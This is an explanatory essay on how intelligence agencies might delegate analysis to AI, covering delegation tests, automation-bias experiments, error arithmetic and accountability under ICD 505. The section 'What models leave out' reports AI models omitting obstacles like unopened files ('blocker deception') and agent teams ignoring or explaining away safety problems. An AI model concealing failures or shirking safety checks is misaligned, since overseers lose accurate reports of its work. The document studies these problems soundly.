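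The list is ordered roughly by how hard each task is for a machine, not by how risky it is to delegate. Translation comes early, but a translation error can get someone arrested. The participants recognized one such problem when they warned against filters that remove everything except the most relevant items, because analysts learn their subject partly by reading material that turns out to be marginal.

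SCSP also suggests treating a machine as a source, much like a human informant, when it finds a pattern that nobody can confirm by hand. Officers would judge it by its record, spot-check a random selection of inputs and look for corroboration elsewhere. This is sensible because agencies have long used sources they can't fully verify. But an agency that replaces its model twice a year has to build a new record each time, which it doesn't have to do with a long-standing informant.

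### Delegation in a chain

Policymakers have already delegated the work before any machine is involved. In *ai and expertise*, an article published by the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, a counterintelligence analyst using the pen name Martin describes intelligence as decision-makers delegating "their senses and sense-making". A policymaker can't sit in on another government's deliberations, and a military planner can't inspect the enemy's missiles, so they rely on an intelligence service to collect the information and work out what it means.

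On this account, an analyst who gives part of her work to a machine is passing on a task that a policymaker gave her. The policymaker has usually not agreed to the second handover and may not know about it. The question is also restated at each handover. Suppose a minister asks whether the coastal state is becoming more dangerous. The analyst turns this into a question about missiles, and her AI agent turns that into a search for arms shipments through the main naval port. Each step is reasonable, but the search would miss drones that arrive by road.

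Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind describe this danger in general terms in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), which is mostly about agents that pass tasks to other agents. They borrow the term "zone of indifference" from the study of organisations, where it means the range of instructions a subordinate carries out without question. Today's models have a very wide one, since they comply with nearly anything that doesn't trigger a safety rule. A slight misunderstanding at the top of a long chain can therefore reach every agent below. Tomašev and colleagues want developers to build agents that stop and query an ambiguous request, even when it is permissible.

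They also list eleven characteristics of a task that affect whether to delegate it. Two are especially useful for intelligence work. Verifiability is how hard and expensive it is to confirm that the result is right, and reversibility is how far someone can undo the effects. Sending an email, for example, is irreversible, unlike drafting one.

### Six tests

Taken together, these frameworks and the known errors of the tools suggest six questions to ask about any task:

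1. How cheaply can someone check the output against its source? A linguist can compare one translated sentence with the recording in a few minutes. Nobody can look up whether the navy will "probably" receive missiles.
2. How costly is an error, and would anyone notice it? An expensive mistake that is obvious at once may do less damage than a cheap one that repeats unseen for a year.
3. Does the agency keep the original? If it does, it can redo the work with a better tool or a new question. If it keeps only the English summary and deletes the recording, the summary's errors become permanent.
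4. How much later judgement rests on the output? A wrong date on a routine shipping notice may affect nothing, but the same mistake on the harbourmaster's call could change the conclusion of the report.
5. Does the output affect a person's rights? It does if it could lead to surveillance, arrest, a refused visa or the exposure of a citizen's name. Official lists of high-impact AI uses apply a version of this test.
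6. Can an adversary shape the input? A foreign service can plant a newspaper article or stage a telephone call, but it has a much harder time altering the agency's own classification guide.

The first two can be combined in a rough calculation. Delegating saves effort overall if

M + C + e × s × H < P + p × H

where M is the cost of running the machine, C the cost of checking its output, e the chance that it makes an error, s the share of errors that the check misses, and H the harm that a missed error does. P is the cost of having a person do the job, and p is the chance that the person gets it wrong.

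Suppose, with invented numbers, that a linguist takes 60 minutes to translate a call and makes a serious error 2 per cent of the time. Machine translation takes one minute of somebody's attention and produces a serious error 10 per cent of the time. A ten-minute check catches 70 per cent of those errors, which leaves 3 per cent. If H is the harm from a serious error, measured in minutes of wasted work, delegation is better when 11 + 0.03H is less than 60 + 0.02H, which means H is below 4,900 minutes, or about 82 hours. By this measure, delegation is better if a bad translation would waste a week of an analyst's time, but not if it would lead a navy to board the wrong ship.

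Good checking can cancel out the advantage. In the same calculation, if a reliable check took 50 minutes, the machine would save almost nothing. Tomašev and colleagues argue that in high-consequence work generally, the overhead of monitoring an AI can make a human the cheaper choice.

The formula is limited because it requires a value for H, and nobody should measure a wrongful arrest in hours of linguists' time. The fifth test therefore has to be separate from the others. When someone's rights are at stake, a person should check the output before anyone acts on it, even if the average error rate looks very low.

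### Five tasks

| Test | Tagging news articles | Translating an intercept that names a suspect | Proposing a classification marking | Summarising fifty reports | Drafting a key judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of checking | Seconds per article | Minutes per sentence, for a linguist with the recording | Minutes, if the guidance covers the case | Low for what the summary includes, hours for what it omits | No source contains the answer |
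| Cost and visibility of an error | Low, but a missing tag is hard to see | High, and fluent English hides it | High if too low; a marking that is too high attracts little notice | Sometimes high, and omissions are hard to see | High, and may take months to show |
| Original kept? | Usually | Yes, if the agency stores the audio | Yes, but nobody can recall a leaked report | Yes | The evidence is, but the analyst never forms her own first view |
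| Later judgement resting on it | Little on each article, more on the index as a whole | A great deal | Little, though it decides who can read the report | A great deal | The report's conclusion |
| Rights affected? | Rarely | Yes | Rarely | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Can an adversary shape the input? | Yes, by publishing articles | Yes, if the speakers suspect a tap | Hardly | Yes, through the underlying reports | Yes, through the evidence |
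| Reasonable use of the machine | Do the work, with people checking samples | Produce a gist; a linguist confirms it before anyone quotes or acts on it | Propose; an officer decides | Give a first overview; the analyst reads the reports that matter | Criticise a draft that the analyst wrote first |

Tagging articles carries the least risk, mainly because each tag matters so little. If a program tags 20,000 articles a day and gets 3 per cent wrong, it makes 600 mistakes. If these are scattered at random, an analyst who searches for a port's name will still find plenty of coverage. If most of them fall in one region's newspapers, she will miss that region's coverage and have no reason to suspect it. Reviewers who check samples should therefore measure the error rate for each language and region as well as the overall rate.

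Some errors are acceptable in a translation made for gist but not in one used for a watch-list entry. A policy on delegation should therefore name the use as well as the task, because approving or forbidding all translation will be wrong for one of these uses.

Proposing classification markings is an attractive task to delegate because an officer has to approve each marking anyway. But as with a triage filter, only one kind of error draws complaints. A marking that is too low may start an investigation, but if a marking is too high, an ally that should have received the report doesn't know to complain. Developers who respond only to complaints will therefore end up with a program that overclassifies. They can avoid this by testing the program on old reports whose correct markings are settled, and counting the markings it sets too high as well as those it sets too low.

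Summarising fifty reports may be the easiest of the five tasks to misjudge, because omissions are harder to find than false statements. Suppose the summary makes twenty statements, each with a citation, and the analyst needs two minutes to check each one. She can find out whether they are all true in forty minutes. But to find out whether something important is missing, she has to read all the reports, which would take five hours at six minutes each and leave her with little need for the summary.

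She could compromise by reading ten of the fifty, chosen at random. If the summary omitted a point that appears in three of the reports, she has about an even chance of reading at least one of them:

1 − (40 × 39 × 38) / (50 × 49 × 48) ≈ 0.50

If the point appears in only one report, her chance falls to 20 per cent. Yet such a point may well be the important one, because a single well-placed source can contradict everybody else.

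A summary can also mislead about the strength of the evidence even when every sentence is true. Suppose twelve of the fifty reports say that missiles are coming, and all twelve go back to one customs officer. "Twelve reports indicate a delivery" is accurate and correctly cited, but the analyst has only one source. To catch this, she or the software has to trace each report to its origin, which the usual sentence-by-sentence check doesn't do.

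The CIA has included help with drafting key judgements among its "basic tasks", yet this task does badly on nearly every test. Tomašev and colleagues would class it as having low verifiability, and they say such tasks need either a highly trusted delegate or expensive oversight. A model can still help a good deal if the analyst writes the judgement first and then asks the model for the best case against it. She can check each of the model's points against the evidence, and she loses a few minutes on a bad one.

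### When the sorting settles the question

All six tests assume that judgement starts after routine work has prepared the material, but there is a serious argument that it starts earlier. Analysts do much of their thinking while they decide which information belongs together, which explanations to consider and what the problem is. Generative AI now takes part in that work, so it can shape a judgement before the analyst realises she is making one.

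The analyst might ask an assistant to organise the week's material on the port. It produces three headings: commercial traffic, naval ceremonies and construction. The harbourmaster's call goes under ceremonies, because the translator chose the word "delegation", and the fencing around pier fourteen goes under construction. She checks several items and finds them sensibly placed, with no false statements to correct. But the call and the fencing, which together would have made her think of missiles, are now under different headings, and she starts looking for an explanation within each one.

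The effect could grow with use, because the assistant also organises next week's material, perhaps with last week's headings as a guide. A colleague at another agency who uses the same model may get the same three headings, and when they compare notes, their agreement looks like independent confirmation. Both also have a fluent account of the week that reads as though somebody understood it. Under time pressure, an analyst may choose among interpretations the software offers instead of working out what the evidence means.

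The table would not show any of this, because most of its rows concern errors that somebody could in principle identify. In *Judgment Under tempo*, Edmondson, a senior analyst at the US Office of Naval Intelligence, makes a related point about digital platforms in general. Edmondson argues that platforms that reward speed and legibility can gradually make deeper understanding harder to sustain, and that these pressures "rarely manifest as immediate error".

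*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) takes a similar argument to a much stronger conclusion. The paper is about military targeting, particularly data fusion, in which a system combines drone video, radar, intercepts and patrol reports into one picture. Older fusion software follows rules that people wrote in advance, or patterns learned from prepared data. Suppose a drone shows four vehicles, a patrol reports a "small convoy" and an intercept mentions fuel for a larger number of trucks. An agent built on a language model could go beyond the older software by deciding that the mismatch is itself significant, sending another sensor to look, and setting how confident it must be before it tells anyone.

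Davidovic argues that these tasks involve interpretation and initiative that people used to provide. On this account, human control over an attack requires at least that a person's judgement be a main part of the explanation of why this target was struck and another wasn't. Data fusion and intelligence analysis often provide most of that explanation. If an agent does the fusion, a person still involved in the process therefore no longer has the kind of control that international proposals on autonomous weapons call for. Davidovic concludes that militaries can't justifiably use such agents for fusion in lethal operations for the foreseeable future.

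Davidovic also answers two objections. The first is that engineers exercised judgement when they designed and tested the agent. Davidovic accepts that this matters, but argues that when an agent keeps revising its own sub-goals and memory, the result is too far removed from what the engineers intended. The second is that people could supervise the agent as it works. But it would make too many decisions too quickly for this to be possible unless another AI system did the supervising, and that system would also have to interpret things. Even a written rule about when to consult a human doesn't fully solve the problem, because the language model has to interpret the rule.

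Davidovic's argument that interpretation moves to the machine applies well to the port report, since the neat headings are a small example of it. The conclusion that human judgement stops mattering applies less well, because it depends heavily on pace. A commander may have minutes to deal with hundreds of sensor feeds, while the analyst has a day or two, can open the recording, and has several colleagues who will argue with her draft. Her position would be closer to the commander's if she relied on an agent to merge thousands of items and watch for signs of an attack. Davidovic also argues from how such agents work, not from an experiment, and acknowledges that it is unclear how far militaries have got in using them for fusion.

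These arguments rightly assume that no analytic task is purely clerical. Even tagging requires somebody to decide which tags exist, and an index with a tag for "port administration" but none for "dual-use construction" will make some questions easier to ask than others. But this was also true when people did the filing. A clerk who put the March call about strengthening the pier in the wrong folder also shaped what later analysts thought, and probably left no explanation.

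One model can now do the work of hundreds of clerks. The clerks' odd decisions differed from one office to the next, so an analyst who was misled by one file might find the truth in another. When every office uses the same model, the same blind spot appears in all the files. An agency can reduce this risk by using models from different developers. It can also ask analysts to spend five minutes writing down their own explanations before they open a machine's summary. To measure the effect, it can give the same fifty reports to two groups, only one of which starts from the summary, and compare the explanations each group considers.

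### What nobody reads

One argument for delegation is that items a machine could read would often otherwise go unread. Suppose 20 of the 3,000 items that reach the port analyst's team in a day matter to her question. She has time to read 60, and by choosing them from senders and subject lines she finds five of the 20. A filter with 70 per cent recall and a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would flag 14 of the 20, along with about 30 irrelevant items. She could read all 44 and have time for 16 more. The filter would still miss six relevant items and influence what she sees, but her own method missed 15 and influenced what she saw at least as much.

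SCSP describes a dilemma in which an agency may make bad decisions if it acts on patterns nobody can verify, but may miss something a machine would have found if it refuses to look for them. It also argues that people who gather and weigh evidence by hand are likely to overlook a key item and become attached to their existing conclusions. Analysts have formal techniques to counter this, such as testing several hypotheses against the same evidence, but they often skip them because they take so long. A model can run a first version of such an exercise in minutes. The result could still be wrong, but a rough challenge to every draft may be more useful than a thorough challenge to one in twenty.

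Delegation might even make an analyst's framing easier to see. At present, most of her reasoning disappears when she finishes the report, including the hypotheses she dropped and her doubts about sources. *After the Intelligence Cycle*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, argues that AI can record these steps as the work proceeds, making the product a searchable log of the analysis as well as a summary. This would help anyone who later wants to know why the radar explanation was dropped. But few people would have time to read the log, and a model's record of its steps may not accurately show what produced its answer.

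Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, warns in *Software-Defined Intelligence* that the intelligence community could become obsolete without radical change. Grunspan and colleagues want to replace the traditional sequence of collection, analysis and dissemination with a system in which all three happen at once and adapt to each other. That would be faster, but it would make the six tests harder to apply. The port report passes from transcript to translation to index to analyst, and somebody can check it at each handover. If an agent collects, interprets and distributes continuously, the agency has to deliberately add stopping points, for example before an item names a citizen or goes to a minister.

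The argument from unread material is the strongest of these, but it supports some kinds of delegation much more than others. It supports having machines transcribe calls that no linguist will ever hear and rank the 2,940 items that the analyst would never open. It is a weaker reason to replace the reports she already reads with summaries, because the summaries would replace attention that a person already gives them. It gives almost no support to machine-drafted key judgements, since an analyst writes only a few a week and no agency has a backlog of them.

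## Do human reviewers catch the machine's errors?

Nearly every cautious plan for automating intelligence work relies on a person to check the result. For example, a linguist confirms a quotation, an officer approves a classification marking, or an editor reads a draft. In experiments, people doing this kind of checking catch only some errors. They tend to do worse when the machine is usually right and its output is hard to verify.

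### Two ways to miss an error

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, without enough independent checking. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong output, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert.

A reviewer of the port report commits the first kind of error if she approves the machine's "delegation" because it fits the sentence. She commits the second kind if a program compares thirty endnotes with their sources and flags two, and she examines and corrects those two closely but skims the other 28 and misses that one of them cites the wrong report. She has worked conscientiously, and the file shows that she dealt with every flag.

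Reviewers are more likely to make mistakes when the machine's errors are rare. If 2 per cent of translations are seriously wrong and a reviewer reads fifty a day, she will see about one bad translation and find nothing in the other 49, however carefully she checks. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Improving a machine can therefore make its reviewers less careful.

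Time pressure makes both mistakes more likely, because checking the original is usually the first thing a hurried reviewer drops. A reviewer with thirty seconds per item can read the English translation but can't listen to the recording.

There is less direct evidence on whether fluent prose hides errors, although it does remove the garbled sentences that used to warn readers of a bad translation. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), in the CIA's journal, warns that analysts may give AI-generated assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative. Some of the trainee family doctors interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a German study, had the same worry about plausible answers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on medical reasoning, calls the idea plausible but says the studies it found did not test it directly.

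### An experiment with 9,000 people

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested automation bias in a national security scenario. They preregistered their hypotheses and recruited about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Britain.

Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by features such as the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more pictures. They had seven or ten seconds for each, and some of the features were partly or wholly hidden. In most rounds, a "team member" then gave them advice, and they could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether this adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had been tested extensively or was still in testing, and whether the advice was right.

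Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an algorithm, the estimated rate varied with their knowledge and experience of AI. It was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 per cent for people with a moderate amount, and fell to 16 per cent for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. The 16 per cent estimate is based on few participants, as only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

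Skill at the task made a similar difference. People who got every practice round right switched their answers after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right. Telling people that the algorithm had been extensively tested raised switching by less than two percentage points.

If the curve holds inside an agency, a short introductory course on AI could leave reviewers more trusting of the machine than no course would. But switching is only an indirect measure of bias, because about half of the advice was correct. The average participant also got just 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, hardly better than guessing, so taking advice was often sensible.

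The experiment also tested the general public on an identification task, rather than analysts on document review. Participants had everything they needed in the picture or the aircraft guide, while a reviewer of a translation has to find the recording, listen to it and know the language.

### Cadets, soldiers and intelligence students

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public from the original experiment who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. They focused on the easier rounds, in which a careful person could see the right answer. After adjusting for practice scores, background in AI and other differences, they estimated that cadets had an 8.3 per cent chance of switching to the AI's advice when it was wrong, compared with 18.2 per cent for the comparison group.

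The researchers suggest that the cadets' training may explain the gap but acknowledge they can't prove it. The cadets were also volunteers, and they answered three years after the public did, when AI was much more familiar. Still, the result is encouraging because it suggests that wrong advice need not sway most people who have been taught to question it.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. This figure is probably too high. It is based on about as many trials as there were easier rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include many in which the participant had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

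*Black Box Warfare* (2026), an Israeli study that used a close replica of a military targeting system, also found distrust. Its abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports two experiments with 2,015 military personnel. Participants showed a strong tendency to reject the machine's advice in favour of human judgement (algorithm aversion), especially when an attack would cause heavy collateral damage. Explaining the system's recommendations reduced this aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation.

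These soldiers knew that a mistake could kill civilians. A reviewer approving her fortieth routine translation of the day has nothing to warn her that a mistake could do serious harm, even if that translation later leads to an arrest. She is probably more likely than the soldiers to trust the machine too much, so the Israeli result is limited reassurance for her agency.

Public trials in which serving analysts check a language model's work are hard to find. Perhaps the closest is an experiment in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2025) with 29 German soldiers on a master's course in intelligence. The soldiers had 30 minutes and 50 news articles to answer questions about the 2017 sarin attack on the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun. Fourteen could use a tool with AI search, automatic summaries and labels for names and places, while the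 other 15 had a keyword search.

The AI group averaged 18.2 points and the other group 11.5. The AI group's probability estimates were also closer to those of seven experienced military analysts, who had no time limit and took nearly four hours on average. The AI helped most with short factual questions and made no significant difference on questions that required longer arguments.

Nitzl and colleagues did not measure whether the soldiers caught the tool's mistakes, but in feedback interviews three participants said they had planned to use the automatic labels to find relevant articles and gave up when they saw that the tool had labelled people as places. The soldiers liked the summaries best, rating them 4.2 out of 5. Users may be put off by obvious errors but still like summaries that leave something out.

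### Doctors who see a wrong suggestion

Medical researchers have measured more directly how wrong advice affects experts. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested category that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

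| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Even the very experienced readers misread more than half of the mammograms for which the system's suggestion was wrong. The system was wrong on three in ten of the later images, so one might have expected them to become suspicious. The effect in a real clinic could be smaller or larger, because the readers knew they were in a study and no patient depended on their answers.

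Later studies found similar results. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, cites a simulation in which 223 health professionals were significantly less accurate with wrong AI advice than with no advice. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which physicians using a language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast imaging decisions, more advanced training strongly protected readers (odds ratio 0.09), but only twenty residents took part.

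One real-world trial found no sign that doctors simply adopted a model's assessments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the clinical notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with those of doctors without it, and a classifier could barely tell the two sets apart. This suggests that people may behave more independently at work than in simulations. But this comparison did not count the errors that doctors caught, and a doctor who writes notes in her usual way can still miss an error.

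Adding a human reviewer can remove correct results as well as wrong ones. In the opioid case, junior lawyers rejected about a third of the relevant documents.

### How many errors survive

If a machine makes errors at rate e and reviewers catch a share c of them, the share of outputs that are still wrong after review is e × (1 − c). If a product depends on n independent steps, the chance that it contains at least one surviving error is

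1 − (1 − e × (1 − c))ⁿ

Suppose 2 per cent of outputs are wrong and reviewers catch 60 per cent of the errors. Then 0.8 per cent of outputs are still wrong after review. If each product takes ten steps, roughly the number behind the port report, about 7.7 per cent of products contain at least one surviving error. The table shows the result under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Wrong outputs left at each step | Products with a surviving error after ten steps |
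|---|---|---|
| No review | 2% | 18.3% |
| Reviewers catch 60% of errors | 0.8% | 7.7% |
| Half of the errors are omissions that nobody catches; reviewers catch 60% of the rest | 1.4% | 13.2% |
| A second reviewer catches 60% of what the first missed | 0.32% | 3.2% |
| A second reviewer catches 20% of what the first missed | 0.64% | 6.2% |
| A better machine errs 0.2% of the time, and less attentive reviewers catch 20% of its errors | 0.16% | 1.6% |

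The catch rate of 60 per cent is an assumption, and the experiments give no consistent figure to replace it. If reviewers caught only 20 per cent of errors, as the least experienced radiologists did, about 15 per cent of products would contain an error. The cadets resisted wrong advice far more often than that, but their task was easier.

The steps in a real report are not fully independent either. A noisy recording can cause errors in transcription, translation and indexing. When errors cluster like this, fewer reports contain any, but the affected reports have several that seem to support each other, as when the wrong name in the intercept matched an existing file. Many surviving errors will also be harmless.

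The last row is relevant to the worry that accurate machines make people careless. Even if reviewers of the better machine caught nothing, only 0.2 per cent of its outputs would be wrong, a quarter of the error rate left after review in the original example. On average, then, a more accurate machine is better even with worse review. But carelessness becomes dangerous when conditions change. If the target starts using a dialect that the model handles badly, the model's error rate could jump to 20 per cent, and reviewers who have seen a year of good translations may take weeks to notice.

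### What models leave out

A machine's summary can omit a document because the machine couldn't open it. Suppose an analyst asks an AI agent to summarise everything the agency holds on a port. The agent can't open the folder containing a human source's report on missile negotiations, so it summarises the other files without mentioning that it couldn't open this one.

Current models sometimes fail to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reported that the two new models did this more often than an earlier model in two tests. The accompanying safety document, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), calls the problem "blocker deception". Extra instructions in the company's coding agent substantially reduce these omissions. An agency could add similar instructions, but it should not rely on the model alone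 to report its own failures. Ordinary software can record which files the agent tried to open and which it could not, and show the list beside the model's summary.

Using several agents can create further gaps. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams in which one agent managed eight others. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less, but the agents couldn't do both.

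Programs written by teams generally caught fewer cases than those written by a single agent. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's average was 59 percentage points below the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most five for the two least capable. The gap did not grow with capability on every task, and on another one Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model.

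Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the finished system was safe. When they noticed a problem outside their own assignment, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to others. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on human bystanders. They tried giving each agent its own reviewer, having the agents review each other, and having the manager review everyone. None reliably closed the gap on the sepsis task, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems.

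The most reliable arrangement combined a written statement of the safety requirements with one agent that was responsible for the whole system and could change any part of it. The tasks were programming and consulting work with deliberately conflicting goals, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about intelligence work. But the same pattern could arise in the port example. One agent translates the call, another files it and a third summarises the file, and none of them is responsible for checking whether "delegation" makes sense next to a photograph of new fencing.

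### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Links to source passages are among the best-supported ways to help reviewers catch errors. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), a preregistered experiment, 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from prepared AI responses. When the responses included sources, participants relied less on wrong answers and more on right ones. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a related finding that people defer more to a machine when its output is harder to check. A link that opens a recording at the right second should therefore help a linguist more than a link to the whole nine-minute file. But links don't show what the machine left out, and they only help if the reviewer opens them.

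Explanations have a weaker record. A study by National Intelligence University (2023), which trains American intelligence officers, found that experienced professionals were more accurate when an AI gave more explainable recommendations. They said they relied on that advice more, but they did not, which is a good reason not to measure trust with a questionnaire. *From Text to Trust* (2025), however, found that analysis written by a language model made no significant difference to people's accuracy or overreliance when they used another AI's predictions about income and reoffending. An explanation can help when it gives the reviewer something to check, but it can also add fluent support for a wrong answer.

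General warnings seem to do little. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which, according to its title, warnings saying "ChatGPT can make mistakes" fail. Prompts that make users stop and think have had mixed results. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several on people reviewing AI-written drafts with planted errors, and most differences in overreliance between groups were not statistically significant.

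Teaching reviewers a system's specific weaknesses may work better than reminding them to be careful. *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence* (Warren, Menthe and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study for the US Air Force, recommends that analysts learn the limits of a system's training data so that they can anticipate its errors. For example, a reviewer who knows that the speech recogniser drops "not" on noisy lines can spend a thirty-second check listening for that word. The recommendation is advice from researchers rather than a measured result.

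Asking reviewers to judge before they see the machine's answer has moderate, mostly indirect support. The cadets gave their own answer first and mostly kept it when the advice was wrong, while the radiologists had a suggestion to accept or reject and were often misled. The tasks are too different for this comparison to prove much. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) is closer evidence because it varied what an AI assistant showed to human raters. When the assistant was wrong, showing its verdict with evidence and reasoning cut the raters' odds of being right by more than half compared with no help. Showing help without the verdict caused no statistically significant loss in these cases, though some of the estimated losses were nearly as large as the smallest significant loss.

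In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), people who resisted planted misinformation tended to read the task carefully at the start and to work more independently after checking the model's response. Those who were misled kept going back to the response. The people who resisted may already have been more careful, so requiring everyone to work as they did might not have the same effect.

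Judging first also takes time, because the reviewer does part of the work herself, so an agency could reserve it for consequential material. For example, a linguist could listen to the sentence about Thursday's arrival and write her own translation before seeing the software's, and use the machine's text for the rest of the call.

Several of these experiments planted errors to measure how well people check, but none tested whether planting errors improves checking. An agency can measure its own reviewers this way during normal work, just as it can plant faults to test a machine grader. Airports already test their X-ray screeners by projecting images of fictional weapons onto scans of real luggage. If reviewers find 30 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate for such errors is probably between 46 and 72 per cent. Planting errors also makes errors more common, which may keep reviewers alert.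 The planted errors must resemble real ones, including omissions, and software must remove them all before release.

Random audits measure the errors that occur naturally. They work best when the auditor starts from the original material and doesn't see the machine's output or the first reviewer's decision, which could sway her in the same way. They are also slow to find rare errors. If 0.8 per cent of reviewed outputs are wrong, an audit of 100 has a 45 per cent chance of finding no errors, and the agency would need to audit about 373 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Omissions are even harder to find, for the same reason that it is hard to find errors by sampling a filter's discarded items. Audits are therefore better for estimating error rates over a year than for catching errors in a particular report.

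In the table, adding a second reviewer looks very effective if the two reviewers catch errors independently. In practice they often read the same fluent English under the same deadline, and each may relax because the other is also checking. A second reviewer is more useful doing a different check, such as listening to the recording while the first checks the endnotes. Someone also has to read the finished report as a whole and have the authority to reopen any earlier step. The evidence for that arrangement comes from teams of software agents, but an agency could try it with people at little cost.

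## Who answers for a judgement that a machine helped to shape?

The officer who approves the port report accepts responsibility for a text that several machines helped to produce. In the United States, ODNI's directive on AI, ICD 505, makes intelligence staff "responsible and accountable" for analysis, decisions and outcomes that draw on AI. In *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, a study for Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) likewise hold that the analysts who produce an assessment remain responsible for weighing the limits of the AI behind it.

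This means an analyst can't excuse an error to an inquiry by saying only that the software was wrong. But "staff" includes the analyst, her reviewer, the people who bought and run the software, and the head of the agency. They knew different things and could have prevented different errors.

### What ICD 505 requires

Several of the directive's other rules are meant to give staff the evidence and power required for accountability, though most leave the agencies some discretion.

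| Duty | What agencies must do | Room for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI produced or "substantially influenced" the data | "Substantially" has no definition, and operational needs, security or the protection of sources can override the rule |
| Power to reject | Make sure staff can review, challenge, reject or replace a machine's findings | Applies "when appropriate" |
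| Traceability | Keep the links between a system's inputs and its outputs | As far as practicable |
| Audits | Periodically audit each system's performance and compliance, with results that staff can verify | The agency audits itself and chooses the interval |
| Model registry | Record every model in a central inventory that other agencies can search | Agencies may list sensitive models in separate registries |
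| Wrong outputs | Have a process for identifying who is accountable for inaccurate, unexpected or biased outputs, and for responding to them | Each agency designs its own process |

The rule on wrong outputs matters most here, because it leaves each agency to decide which of its staff should answer for an error. The agency must at least tell users how to report bad results, and deal with the reports. Staff must also understand the appropriate use of each system and are accountable for keeping to it. An analyst who quotes a translation tool's output in a report has broken a rule if her agency approved the tool only for gists, but her position is much less clear if the agency never wrote down what the tool was for.

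The directive has three main exceptions. It doesn't cover tests of a product an agency is thinking of buying. It doesn't cover AI that a parent department supplies to an intelligence agency, provided the AI serves no intelligence purpose and runs outside the intelligence networks. And only its section on risk management applies to free public AI that an agency uses lawfully, unmodified and on the same terms as everybody else. So if the port analyst pastes a foreign newspaper article into a free chatbot, the directive requires no registry entry, audit or notice to the reader, although the sourcing rules still apply to her report.

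Agencies can also waive the minimum risk-management practices. They must report each waiver within three days to the chief AI officer for the whole intelligence community, who makes it available to ODNI's civil liberties officer. A waiver doesn't affect the rule that staff remain responsible.

ODNI issued the directive on 17 January 2025, three days before the change of administration, and later made technical amendments. More changes may follow, as Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026) reported in March that the office was writing new policy to speed up the use of AI. But the principle looks fairly secure, because the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) includes clear lines of accountability among the aims of a new presidential memorandum.

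### When is it fair to blame someone?

Being answerable for a report means having to explain it, correct it and deal with the consequences. An agency can give anyone that duty by writing it into a job description. Deserving blame is different, because a person deserves blame only for something she could reasonably have avoided. Philosophers usually require that she knew, or should have known, what she was doing, and that she had control over it. Aristotle excused many acts done in ignorance or under compulsion. In a workplace, it also matters whether she had a real chance to refuse, because an employee may have a formal right to refuse but no practical way to use it.

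The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines can leave nobody who meets these conditions. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer answers for defects, and the operator answers for how she uses it, because she can predict what it will do. But a machine that learns acts on rules that nobody wrote, and if it keeps learning in use, the rules change after delivery. So neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict its behaviour. Matthias concluded that it would be unjust to blame either, and that society must give up such machines or accept a "responsibility gap" that its traditional concepts can't close.

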